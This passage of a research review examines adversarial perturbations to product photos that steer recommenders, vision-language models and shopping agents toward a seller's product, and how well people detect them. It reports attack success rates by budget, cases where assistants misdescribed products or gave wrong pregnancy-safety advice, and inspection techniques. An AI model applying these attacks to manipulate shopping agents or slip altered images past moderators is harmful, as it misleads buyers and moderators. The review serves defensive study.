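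| 14 | 92% / 56% | 95% / 49% | 63% / 55% | 93% / 60% |
| 16 | 96% / 64% | 98% / 60% | 80% / 55% | 96% / 95% |
| 18 | 99% / 61% | 99.8% / 56% | 92% / 55% | 99% / 99% |
| 20 | 99.8% / 60% | 99.8% / 54% | 98% / 59% | 99.8% / 97% |

The Square attack was by far the most visible. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues attribute this partly to Square using its whole budget on every photo, whereas attacks such as NES stop as soon as they succeed. At a budget (ε) of 12, the average total change was 8.5 for Square and 4.7 for NES. NES needed a budget of 25 to succeed every time. Human accuracy was 68% at that budget and 82% at a budget of 50.

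The researchers correctly conclude that no attack had a 100% success rate while escaping human detection, but in this experiment Bandits succeeded almost every time without people reliably noticing it. At a budget of 20, it fooled the system on 499 of 500 pairs of faces, and the majority vote was right 54% of the time. Each accuracy figure appears to rest on about 100 images, so guessing alone would often produce results five points above or below 50%.

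The majority vote probably makes people look better than they are individually. If eleven people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. When people can see the changes to some extent, a single moderator would therefore do worse than the table suggests. The lowest figures in the table are hard to interpret because "cannot tell" is never the right answer, so the chance level may be somewhat below 50%.

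### Comparing an image with its original

Experiments that show the original and adversarial versions of an image together test whether people can see any difference, which is a narrower question than a moderator faces. Three of these experiments give figures or comparisons for common attacks.

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter personal photos so that other people can't easily use them to train an image generator. In its experiment, 26 volunteers saw high-resolution photos of faces, each beside its altered version, and either picked the altered one or said the two were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each budget, for a total of 780 answers per budget. The volunteers were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

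With three possible answers, random guessing gives 33%, so Xu and colleagues conclude that changes at 4/255 are visually indistinguishable. The design does not support this so firmly, because every pair contained an altered photo and "the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference would have scored 0% by saying so, or 50% by guessing between the two photos. A result of 35% could mean that everyone guessed, or that volunteers spotted the altered photo in about a third of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. The number of "same" answers would help to decide between these readings, but the paper reports only the overall error rate.

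The large rise between 4/255 and 16/255 is more reliable evidence because the researchers asked the same question about the same kind of photo at each budget. At 16/255, most people could clearly see which face was altered.

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, asked 36 people to rate 31 pairs of photos, with the original always on the left and the altered version on the right. The photos came from research on software that locates people's joints in an image. A rating of 1 meant no visible difference, 2 a visible but not annoying difference, and 3 an annoying one. The average rating was 1.14 at an attack strength of 1/255, 1.44 at 4/255, 1.96 at 8/255, 2.54 at 16/255 and 2.86 at 32/255.

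The researchers used these ratings to estimate the probability that a person would see a difference: about 1% at 1/255 and 2/255, 17% at 4/255, 48% at 8/255, 78% at 16/255 and 98% at 32/255. The estimates for small budgets are too low. They match the part of a fitted bell curve above a score of 2, but a rating of 2 already means the person saw a difference.

The average ratings limit the possible share of answers that reported a visible difference. At 4/255, the average was 1.44, which is 0.44 above the minimum. If nobody chose 3, then 44% of the answers must have been 2, and if nobody chose 2, then 22% must have been 3, so the share was between 22% and 44%. The same reasoning gives 48% to 96% at 8/255, at least 77% at 16/255, and 7% to 14% at 1/255. The share at 1/255 may include people who imagined a difference because they expected one. The researchers included no pairs of identical images,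 which could have measured this.

Göpfert and colleagues did include identical pairs when they tested their attack confined to complex regions, described above. Their 35 participants judged 240 pairs, in which each of 80 photos appeared once beside an identical copy, once beside a version altered by a standard attack, and once beside a version altered by the confined attack. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and participants then had unlimited time to answer "identical" or "different".

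People rarely called identical pairs different. They called the standard attack's images different from the originals more often than not, and usually called the confined attack's images identical to them. But they called the confined pairs different more often than they did identical pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Some of the confined changes were therefore visible, at least to a person with the original beside them. The researchers' conclusion that people do not perceive the confined images as different from the originals is therefore too strong.

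The table covers the four studies that give results by budget. The percentages measure different things, so comparing figures along a row is safer than comparing them down a column.

| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Label each image; share of altered images caught | not tested | 27% | 42% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Label each image; share of altered images caught | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
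| Xu and colleagues | Pick the altered image from a pair; share correct | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| Shah and colleagues | Rate a pair; share reporting a difference, from average ratings | 22–44% | 48–96% | 77–100% |

Detection rises with the budget ε in every row, but no single value of ε marks the point where changes become visible. At 8/255, which many shopping studies use, people noticed from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of altered images. Researchers who call an attack imperceptible because it stays within 8/255 therefore need to test that attack on people.

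### From the laboratory to a shop

These experiments mostly used faces, birds, people in various poses and general photo collections. Göpfert and colleagues used the images closest to product photos, including everyday objects such as an umbrella. Lin and colleagues showed people altered product photos but did not ask about tampering. White backgrounds and small thumbnails also affect what people can see, so the detection rates above may be too high or too low for a marketplace.

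In every experiment, participants knew from the question that they should look for an alteration or a difference. Shoppers have no such task, so they have a much stricter cut-off for deciding that an image has been altered. Their sensitivity (d′) may also be lower because they are thinking about something else.

A stricter cut-off alone would greatly reduce the share of altered images that viewers catch. If a viewer were as sensitive as the participants who judged M-Attack-V2 but called only 1% of clean images altered, the formula predicts that they would catch about 32% of the altered images at 16/255 and 7% at 8/255. These figures are extrapolations from a simple model, but they show why a hit rate from a detection test is a poor estimate of how often ordinary shoppers would object.

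The experiments also had a much higher proportion of altered images than a marketplace presumably would. Half of the images in the first M-Attack-V2 experiment were altered, as were four-fifths of those in the bird survey, and every pair of photos that Xu and colleagues showed included an altered one. People are more willing to report something when they expect to find it, and someone who has approved hundreds of ordinary listings in a row has less reason to suspect the next one.

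Most of the studies also did not measure attack success for the particular images people judged. The images people missed could be the weaker ones, which might also have failed to mislead the model. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people only successful attacks. A test for online shopping would need to do the same, and to record which photos both changed the model's recommendation and escaped the viewer's notice.

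### Changes that people do not notice

A photo could also influence shoppers without their noticing anything wrong with it. This would help a seller, who wants both the shopper and the assistant to prefer the product. Cherep and colleagues found that visible edits can shift people's choices, but this finding may not apply to changes that people can't see.

Some evidence suggests that perturbations made for models can also affect people. Göpfert and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which certain kinds of adversarial image worsened human decisions when people had limited time. People glancing at a page of search results also spend little time on each image, but making more mistakes about an image does not mean they would prefer the product in it.

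Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, looked for such effects in the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognise objects. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second. Over six days, the researchers used the recordings to improve a computer model of these neurons, then used it to calculate perturbations that would change the neurons' responses as much as possible.

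Neurons at these sites normally respond more strongly to some categories of image than to others. On average, a total change of about 4 was enough to make an image from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size would move each colour value by about 2.6 units out of 255. A total change of 10 raised the average response to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories. The neurons responded measurably even to a total change of 1, which Guo and colleagues describe as barely noticeable to humans.

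The neurons were still about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary image network, and roughly as sensitive as networks trained to withstand attacks. The neurons may be more sensitive than this, because the researchers had only an approximate model of them.

A seller could not copy this method because it requires days of recordings from the brain it targets. The perturbations in shopping studies are designed to mislead image encoders and may have little effect on neurons. The monkey also made no choices in the experiment, so the recordings can't show whether a stronger response would make anyone more likely to buy a watch.

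## Why people who know what to look for can sometimes spot them

An informed inspector is someone who knows that sellers may alter photos and has learned the typical signs. These signs exist because an attack calculates whether to raise or lower each colour value instead of changing the values at random. The resulting changes can have a texture, or even a shape, that a camera would be unlikely to produce.

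### Grain, repeated patterns and faint shapes

The attack treats the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately, so grain or mottled colour appears on flat backgrounds. If it raises red and blue by 4 and lowers green by 4, a grey pixel turns faintly pink, while its neighbour may turn faintly green. These specks are easier to see on a studio backdrop than on knitwear, which masks them. Viewers can also check the product's outline, because even the attack that Göpfert and colleagues confined to busy regions left some marks around strong edges, although they were harder to see.

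Fine patterns that repeat across a photo probably come from how networks process images. Older image networks apply the same small filters at every position, so a pattern that misleads the network in one part of a blank background tends to work in the next part too. Many newer encoders cut the image into a fixed grid of squares and process each square as a unit. Zhao and colleagues found that the changes calculated for these encoders follow the squares and come in sharp spikes. These changes could plausibly produce a regularly spaced texture, but the study did not test whether people can see one.

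Göpfert and colleagues remark that anyone who looks at several examples can quickly learn the typical patterns, which depend on the network under attack. This is an informal observation, since their participants received no training. If they are right, an inspector who has learned one attack's patterns may still miss another attack.

The most revealing sign is a faint shape of whatever the model is meant to see. Zhang and colleagues write that attacks on CLIP encoders tend to produce some visible features, which attentive users could detect in some cases. They call their own attacks "not fully imperceptible" even at 4/255 or 8/255. Visibility varies by image. They describe the changes as barely noticeable in a picture of an Apple Watch altered at 4/255, and more apparent in a screenshot of a newspaper article, apparently altered at 8/255.

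In their clearest demonstration, the researchers started from random pixels instead of a photo and adjusted them until the image's embedding matched the text "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared, along with legible fragments of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". When they asked the assistant Grok to base a new picture on this image, it produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. The attack had no product photo to stay close to, so the shapes are probably much stronger than any in a shop listing. In a listing, the shapes may also coincide with the product's own lines. For example, the outline of a Rolex would largely overlap that of a cheap watch, where an inspector already expects edges.

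### Why attacks that work on many models may show their target

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that these visible features may partly explain why their images work on so many models. A change that exploits one network's quirks may do little to another network. But networks that recognise watches probably all respond to some of the same features, such as a round dial with hands. A perturbation that faintly adds those features could mislead many networks at once, and people might see it because they use the same features to recognise watches.

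Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) provide some support in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They calculated perturbations for 200 photos on 270 different networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photo per network. They then averaged each photo's 2,700 results, so that the quirks of single networks largely cancelled out and shared features remained. A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but the averages contained recognisable outlines, such as that of a shark. For one attack, participants who saw only the averaged perturbations, rescaled to make them easier to see, picked the right object from 20 categories about 81% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

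The averaged perturbations also worked better on other networks. At a strength of about 5/255, they cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 82% to 13%, while perturbations from a single network cut it to 63%. This fits the conjecture, but averaging could also help for other reasons, which Menn and colleagues do not rule out.

Most of their evidence comes from attacks meant to make the network give any wrong answer. Those perturbations contained faint negatives of the object in the photo, which lowered its contrast. A seller needs one particular wrong answer, and attacks with that aim produced subtler results. A hen altered to pass as a cock gained a larger, redder comb, and a Siamese cat altered to pass as a tiger gained orange fur and stronger stripes. When the two objects were very different, such as a car and a snake, different networks produced different features, which tended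 to cancel out.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Elsayed and colleagues, tested whether people respond to such features in the altered photos themselves. Any added noise might make a photo harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed people photos with the same perturbation flipped, which keeps its size but breaks its match with the picture. They concluded that the specific combination of perturbation and photo matters to human vision. Menn and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 10% for images shown for less than a tenth of a second.

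If the conjecture holds, inspectors should find shapes related to the target more often in transfer attacks than in white-box attacks on a single model, which may leave only grainy noise. Zhao and colleagues report that their successful transfer attacks had "clearer target-related shapes in the perturbation" than their failed ones, but they rely on selected examples and give no count.

### What each aid adds

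A warning helps people interpret an oddity they have already noticed. Image scaling attacks hide a second picture that appears when software shrinks the first. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024), most participants found something wrong with a set of cat and dog pictures that included such images. But only two said someone had tampered with the pictures, and five blamed noise. Others thought "the dogs had too many cat features" or the sample was biased. Warned participants would presumably have thought of tampering sooner. However, a warning can make people suspicious of clean photos without improving their sensitivity (d′).

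Sample images should improve sensitivity itself, because they show people what an alteration looks like. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that even untrained people could usually identify the cause when an image altered at 8/255 misleads a model. But everyone in their bird-photo survey saw samples before judging images, so the survey can't show how much the samples helped.

It also helps to know which object to look for. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had mistaken strange images for familiar objects and asked them to guess which objects. In one experiment, 200 people matched images resembling television static to labels such as "robin", and 81% of them did better than chance. In another, people saw handwritten digits altered to fool a network, and 89% of them guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance. These images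 were much stranger than a doctored product photo, and the digits could have up to 14% of their pixels changed. An inspector who expects a Rolex may also start to see one in harmless grain, so it is wise to examine some clean photos in the same way.

Zooming in makes fine grain easier to see and lets the inspector study an empty corner of the image without the product in view. But it can't restore detail that the marketplace discarded when it shrank the file.

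With the original photo, an inspector can subtract one image from the other and amplify the result. Take a patch of light-grey background, four pixels by four, that an attacker has changed by 4 levels at every pixel. For simplicity, each pixel has one brightness value:

$$
x = \begin{pmatrix} 231 & 230 & 229 & 230 \\ 230 & 231 & 230 & 229 \\ 229 & 230 & 230 & 231 \\ 230 & 229 & 231 & 230 \end{pmatrix}
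\qquad
x' = \begin{pmatrix} 227 & 226 & 225 & 234 \\ 226 & 227 & 234 & 233 \\ 225 & 234 & 234 & 227 \\ 234 & 233 & 227 & 226 \end{pmatrix}
$$

On screen, both patches look like pale grey. Subtracting x from x′ leaves only +4 and −4. The inspector then multiplies these differences by 16 and adds 128, so that no change appears as mid-grey:

$$
128 + 16\,(x' - x) = \begin{pmatrix} 64 & 64 & 64 & 192 \\ 64 & 64 & 192 & 192 \\ 64 & 192 & 192 & 64 \\ 192 & 192 & 64 & 64 \end{pmatrix}
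$$

A light diagonal stripe now stands out against a dark background. The stripe differed from its surroundings by 8 levels in the altered photo and differs by 128 here. Over a whole image, many such stripes might form the outline of a dial or a shoe.

An inspector without the original can see the change nearly as well by raising the contrast, provided the background is flat. If the inspector guesses that the patch was originally an even 230 and amplifies differences from that value, the stripe comes out at 176 to 192 and its surroundings at 48 to 80. This fails on knitwear, where the fabric's own variation of about 30 levels would hide the 4-level change. A pure white background works best, because the inspector knows that every value there should be 255.

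Amplification makes the harmless marks of compression and cheap cameras more visible along with any perturbation, so speckle alone is weak evidence of an attack. A recognisable shape unrelated to the scene is harder to explain as compression. Subtraction also requires two files that line up exactly. If the marketplace has cropped or resized the listed photo, the difference image will be full of outlines caused by the misalignment.

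An inspector rarely has the original photo. If the seller copied a manufacturer's publicity photo, the original may still be online, but the alteration could mislead a reverse image search just as it misleads the assistant. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of Donald Trump so that an encoder would match it to Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

Even models that the attack fools can detect the manipulation when they see the original image beside the altered one. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking a picture of a woman beside a version altered to resemble a man. The models did not recognise the two as the same person, but when asked which image was manipulated, all three chose correctly, citing visible noise.

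### When the assistant describes the wrong product

Sometimes the assistant's answer is easier to check than the photo. In one attack with a budget of 16/255, Grok praised the "Air Jordan styling" of worn-out, unbranded shoes. Even a shopper who saw no grain in the photo could notice that the description didn't fit it. From the description, an auditor would also learn which shape to look for in the photo.

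Longer answers give more of these clues. Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to resemble the acne drug Roaccutane, which can cause severe birth defects. When they asked Grok whether the product was safe in pregnancy, it said no and explained the risks of Roaccutane by name. When they asked for a single sentence, Grok still wrongly said no but didn't name Roaccutane. Shoppers who want only a quick recommendation therefore miss much of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers encourage assistants to explain their reasoning, which would make such mismatches easier to catch.

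Some answers are too vague to help people spot an altered image. The shopping agent ChatGPT Atlas chose a candy watch whose image the researchers had altered to resemble an Apple Watch, and called it "more premium" than its competitors. That description is odd for candy, but it includes no brand name and would not seem odd for a cheap real watch.

An assistant may also detect the alteration and still be misled. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, described part of an image as "glitchy". In another type of response, it zoomed in on a central area it had flagged as uncertain, but its final answer stayed close to the attackers' target. A user who reads only the final answer would miss these remarks.

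Assistants also misidentify ordinary photos, so a wrong description doesn't prove an attack. "Air Jordan styling" might even be a fair description of shoes that openly imitate Air Jordans. It would help to ask the assistant about a second, independently taken photo of the same shoes. If it no longer mentions Air Jordans, the first photo is worth examining more closely.

### Whether training helps

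Little research has tested whether training or experience helps people spot adversarial images, and the studies described so far do not compare trained and untrained inspectors. The closest before-and-after test comes from medicine. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to add signs of cancer to breast X-rays or remove them. Five radiologists first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images.

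| Years in breast imaging | Altered images caught, before and after | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Two radiologists caught many more altered images after the lesson, and Zhou and colleagues say the training showed promise. But one of them, who had 13 years of experience, also rejected many more real images. Her d′ was 0.41 before the lesson and 0.36 after it, so she had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the images apart. The other, who had 12 years, may have improved, but she recognised almost every real image both times, which makes her d′ too unstable to confirm it. The least experienced radiologist caught fewer altered images than before. Experience did not predict performance before the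 lesson either, since the best result came from someone with 7 years and the worst from someone with 14.

The study applies to shopping only by analogy, because its alterations were realistic changes to tissue. They didn't need to include the grain or target shapes that someone inspecting product photos would look for. Teaching people to spot noise might work better if the noise looks similar from one photo to the next.

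Research on morphed passport-style photos, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same identity document, offers another analogy. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022), observers who could compare each suspect photo with another image became more accurate, on average, with every 100 pairs they judged. The researchers call this finding preliminary but see it as an argument for training. They could not draw the same conclusion for observers who judged single photos, as marketplace moderators normally do. However, the single-photo test had 184 images instead of 400 pairs, so observers had less practice and less chance to show improvement.

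## Weak-to-strong tests when the attacker can inspect the model

In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) tested attacks from weak to strong on recommenders that use product photos to rank new items. They concluded that success is "not dependent on a highly noticeable change" in the photo. Even a well-trained inspector could therefore miss many attacks, because the changes may be too small to see. They also note that stronger attacks do become visible, so experts who know what to look for can identify the altered images.

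Liu and Larson's main results use a large perturbation budget, 32/255. With that budget and full access to the recommender, an attacker could put a new product in the top five recommendations of more than 20,000 users on average, out of about 34,000. With its original photo, the product reached the top five of 35 users. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, people who compared altered photos with the originals rated changes of 32/255 as close to annoying. Liu and Larson chose strong attacks to find out how vulnerable the recommenders are, and argue that large marketplaces can't check every photo by hand anyway. Their main results show that a visible attack can work very well, but not whether a less visible one would.

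### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that attacks do not need visible changes could mean three things, each needing different evidence: that some attacks succeed with changes people don't notice, that most attacks do, or that success does not rise with the size of the change.

One example is enough to show that some attacks succeed without people noticing, provided the model chooses the product because of the altered photo and people who look at the same photo find nothing wrong with it. To show that most attacks do this, researchers need to count the photos that meet both conditions in a representative sample of products and models. To show that success does not rise with the size of the alteration, they need a strength sweep, which repeats one attack on the same photos with alterations of several sizes.

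Suppose an attacker tries to promote ten products. For three of them, the smallest budget that works is 4/255. Four more need 8/255, two need 16/255, and no budget works for the last one. A sweep would find success rates rising from 30% to 70% to 90%. If people notice nothing at 4/255 and nearly everything at 16/255, some attacks succeed inconspicuously. Whether most do depends on what people notice at 8/255. A single test at 16/255 would find only the 90% rate, and readers could wrongly conclude that all nine successes needed a change that large.

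Liu and Larson's conclusion fits the claim that some attacks succeed inconspicuously. It would still be true if success rose steeply with size.

### How to read a strength sweep

At a budget of zero, the photo is unaltered and the model chooses the product as often as it normally would. Any attack that works will therefore show a rise in success at some point as the budget increases. It is more useful to know whether most of that rise comes before people begin to notice the changes.

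A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, because every photo within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255 of it. If S is again the strength of the model's preference for the product, then:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le 4/255} S(x') \;\le\; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le 8/255} S(x')$$

In practice, measured success can still fall as the budget grows. The attacker's search may miss the best perturbation, or the test may differ from the conditions the attacker prepared for, for example by showing different products on the page. A fall therefore reflects the attack method and doesn't mean that the model resists large changes better than small ones. A flat result can also mislead, because an attack that already succeeds 98% of the time at the smallest budget has almost no room to improve.

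Larger changes also damage the photo more, and the damage alone could affect the model's choice. A model that can't recognise a product may pick the wrong one by accident, or a rough-looking photo may stand out from its neighbours. Researchers can check for this by adding random noise of the same size to the same photos. If the noise works as well as the attack, the damage explains the success. They should repeat this check at every size in the sweep, because noise that is harmless at 8/255 may confuse a model at 32/255.

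The noise also has to match the attack in more than ε, because noise spread evenly over the allowed range has a much smaller mean squared change than an attack that uses nearly its whole budget. The attack's perturbation flipped upside down would be a closer match, similar to the control Elsayed and colleagues used in their experiment with people.

### A recommender attack in small steps

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) is an early test of a product-photo attack at increasing strength. The attack alters the photo in steps, each changing a colour value by at most one unit, so eight steps stay within a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps within 20/255. The researchers chose 100 random user-product pairs and counted how often the attack moved the product into that user's top 20. This would almost never happen by chance, since the clothing catalogue had about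 455,000 items and the electronics catalogue about 225,000.

Success rose with every step in all four versions of the attack, which differed in how much the attacker knew. The photos got worse at the same time, and the researchers stopped at 20 steps because noise showed on white backgrounds beyond that point. The results therefore don't show whether success kept rising once the noise was visible.

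After 20 steps, an attacker with full access to one of the recommenders had moved the product into the top 20 for 91% of the clothing pairs and 60% of the electronics pairs. The product ranked first for 79% of the clothing pairs and 45% of the electronics pairs. The attack succeeded less often for electronics, but photos also matter much less there, improving the recommender's accuracy by only 2%, compared with 23% for clothing.

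Much of the effect came well before the 20-step limit. In one version, the attacker could inspect the image network but learned about the rest of the recommender only by watching the product's rank change. This attack moved the product into the top 20 for about half of the clothing pairs after 8 steps. The same result took 15 steps when the attacker tried fewer test images per step and so had a rougher idea of which changes would help. The amount of change needed for a given success rate therefore depended partly on how much the attacker had learned about the system.

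The size of the changes alone had very little effect. One variant altered the photos in steps of the same size but calculated the changes in a way that did not carry over from its test images, and it did not raise the success rate. This variant works much like a random-noise control, though the researchers did not include it for that purpose. They also replaced the product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, which is about as visible as a change can be. This raised products by thousands of places on average, but the catalogues were so large that the products almost never reached the top of anyone's list.

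Products that already ranked fairly high for a user needed less change, and so fewer steps, than those that started far down the list. An average success rate at a given step therefore combines both groups.

### Penalties instead of a fixed limit

Du and colleagues varied attack strength by adjusting two penalties, with no fixed cap on how much a colour value may change. Their attack, on a VLM that ranks ten products, weighs a product's rank against these penalties. One penalises the total amount of change, and the other penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, which discourages grain. Weaker penalties generally make the changes more visible, so comparing several settings gives a rough strength sweep.

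The researchers attacked each product in a list in turn and averaged the number of places they gained. The maximum average gain is 4.5 places, because the first product can't rise, the second can gain one place, and so on up to nine places for the last.

| Penalties | Average places gained | Share of the 4.5-place maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, on both amount and grain | 1.53 | 34% |
| Moderate, on both amount and grain | 2.25 | 50% |
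| Moderate, on amount only | 2.31 | 51% |
| Moderate, on grain only | 2.72 | 60% |
| None | 2.29 | 51% |

These gains apparently also include the effect of changing the product's description. The 2.25 figure matches the study's result for altering text and photo together, while altering the photo alone gained 1.3 places. The table therefore shows how the penalties affected the combined attack, and it overstates the photo's contribution.

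Relaxing both penalties from strong to moderate increased the product's gain in rank by almost half. Removing the penalty on the amount of change raised the gain further, to 2.72 places, but produced obvious distortions. Removing the penalty on grain made little difference. The amount of change evidently affected both the product's rank and the photo's appearance more than grain did.

The attack without penalties was not the strongest, even though it could make any change that the others could. Du and colleagues suggest that it became too specialised. It was optimised to make the model begin its answer with the product's name in first place, but in the tests the model sometimes wrote an introduction first, and the attack failed. If they are right, the lower figure is due to this mismatch and is not evidence that larger changes stop helping. In one of their examples, a product in eighth place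 rose to sixth under all four settings with penalties, and to first without them.

The amount of change needed also varied widely between products. Some rose considerably in the rankings after minor changes that left the photo looking plausible, while others, including one that went from last place to first, rose substantially only when the photo had obvious artifacts. Du and colleagues don't report how many products fell into each group, so their results support the claim that some attacks succeed inconspicuously but don't show whether most do. They also judged visibility from the images and didn't use random noise to control for the effect of image damage.

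The penalty may have made some photos look worse than necessary. It counts changes to the product more heavily than changes to the background, so it favours changes to the background. These could be easier to see when the background is plain white. The study did not test this explanation.

### Halving the budget for a shopping agent

Seip and Hein tested two budgets on shopping agents. Their mock shop shows five fashion products of the same kind, without prices, and the agent has to choose one. They altered photos of 40 products, from T-shirts to watches, and tested each photo on 25 pages with different competitors, moving it through all five positions.

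With a budget of 8/255, the agents chose the altered product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the original photos. The 83.7% is an average over four open VLMs and several types of instruction, with results from 64% to 99%, and excludes runs in which the agent made no clear choice. These were rare for most models, but under one type of instruction EvoCUA failed to choose in 30% of runs with altered photos and 38% with clean ones. If all of those runs were counted against the attack, its advantage in that setting would almost disappear.

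The researchers then halved the budget for one model, Qwen3-VL, using 12 of the products. Without an attack, this model chose a given product about 20% of the time.

| How the agent responds | Chosen at 4/255 | Chosen at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, with the instructions used to prepare the attack | 60.3% | 98.6% |
| Reasons first, with other instructions | 64.0% | 98.2% |
| Acts without written reasoning | 36.3% | 86.0% |

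The attack clearly succeeded more often with larger perturbations. At 4/255, it kept slightly more than half of its advantage over a clean photo when the agent reasoned first, but only about a quarter when the agent acted without written reasoning. Even without written reasoning, the altered photo won 36% of the time, well above the usual 20%.

The drop may overstate how much the attack needs the larger budget, because Seip and Hein kept all other settings from 8/255 and note that adjusting them might reduce the drop. The figures for 4/255 are therefore best read as a lower bound on what this kind of attack could achieve at that size. At the other end of the sweep, with success at 98%, a test at 16/255 could hardly show an improvement, even if the larger budget made the attack more reliable in other shops.

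A budget that works in one shop can also be much less effective in another. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, agents chose photos altered at 8/255 50.5% of the time on average, versus 11.2% for clean ones. Qwen3-VL chose the altered photos 89% of the time, but GLM-4.6V, another open model, chose them only 26% of the time. The photos took up less of the screen on this site, and the agents could also consider prices, ratings and room types. Tests in a shop with no prices may therefore overstate how much an altered photo affects agents' choices on a marketplace.

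Differences between products also remained, and most models were easier to push towards products they already tended to choose. A seller whose photo is already competitive may therefore need to change it less than a seller whose photo the model rarely chooses. This fits the pattern in the 2020 recommender study.

### The same size with different results

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* includes the random-noise control that most of these tests lack. Its benchmark has 200 shop screens, each with a cheap and an expensive product, and the agent's task is to buy the cheap one. The attack, PriceBlind, alters the photo of the expensive product. The table shows how often Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent that operates a phone, chose the expensive product.

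| Change to the shop page | Expensive product chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Random noise at 8/255 | 7% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 32% |
| Visible pop-up | 45% |
| PriceBlind at 8/255 | 82% |

Random noise led to about 6 more wrong purchases in 200 than clean photos did, and PriceBlind led to about 156 more. Damage to the photo is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even if the noise was somewhat weaker than the attack in mean squared change. A second agent, AppAgent, chose the expensive product 79% of the time under attack and 4% of the time without it.

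PriceBlind calculates its changes with knowledge that a real seller might lack, such as the screenshot or page layout and where the product appears in it. The attack in Seip and Hein's shop had to work in any of the five positions and beside products that the attacker had not seen.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* tests only one budget, 8/255, so it can't show how success depends on ε. It does vary how strongly the attack pulls the photo's embedding towards those of cheap goods. As this pull increased, success rose from 72% to 82% and then slipped to 79%. LPIPS, for which higher scores mean less similar images, rose throughout, from 0.030 to 0.052. The last increases in the pull made the photos look less like the originals without making the attack more successful. This does not show that a larger budget would be useless, because the increases changed the balance between the attack's aims and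 not the budget.

The study calls its changes imperceptible and rates the attack's stealth as high, based on the perturbation budget and LPIPS. Neither the main text nor the appendices include ratings by people. The 82% result is therefore good evidence that a change of this size can mislead the agent, but weak evidence that a shopper or moderator would miss it.

Seip and Hein also found that attacks allowed to change a photo's colour values by the same amount can have very different effects. They compared their own attack with three others at a limit of 8/255, and the other three won 61%, 31% and 20% of choices on average. The weakest was the method of Wu and colleagues, which relies on public CLIP encoders. Its photos did no better than clean ones.

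A larger change can weaken an attack. Adding strong random noise to the altered photos increased the largest changes to about 40 units, but Qwen3-VL then chose the product 21% of the time instead of 93%, because the noise had obscured the pattern that the attack relied on. An attack's effect depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size, so a photo can look obviously damaged and still have no special influence on the model.

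### Visible labels and hidden noise

A readable message on a photo is much easier to see than noise at 8/255, but it was less effective in both studies that compared them. The "Best Deal" label won 32% of choices, while PriceBlind won 82%. Agents chose the product 35.5% of the time when Seip and Hein placed the words "Choose this product" on a pale box across the top of its photo, compared with 83.7% when Seip and Hein used their own attack.

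The effect of the label depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Qwen3-VL chose the labelled product up to 55% of the time when it reasoned first, but only 24% when it acted without written reasoning. For Kimi-VL, the label made little difference under any instructions. Seip and Hein attribute this to the model's tendency to choose the first product on the page, which their hidden noise overrode.

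This comparison favours the noise in one respect, because the researchers calculated each perturbation to suit the model, while each label had a single fixed wording. Other words might have worked better or worse. The results still show that making a change conspicuous is not enough to make it effective, and that an attack can work while being much less conspicuous than a label.

### One budget and two very different models

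*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested two open VLMs as shopping agents in a mock store. All three attacks had a budget of 16/255, twice that of the previous two studies. Two of them used the agent's own model to calculate the changes, while the third used four public CLIP encoders. The study ran 630 trials for each combination of model and attack.

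With clean photos, the older model, LLaVA-v1.5, bought the right product in 90.2% of trials. Under the three attacks, that rate fell to 47.4%, 46.2% and 33.1%. Qwen2.5-VL was much less affected: its rate fell from 98.3% to 93.5%, 92.3% and 84.5%.

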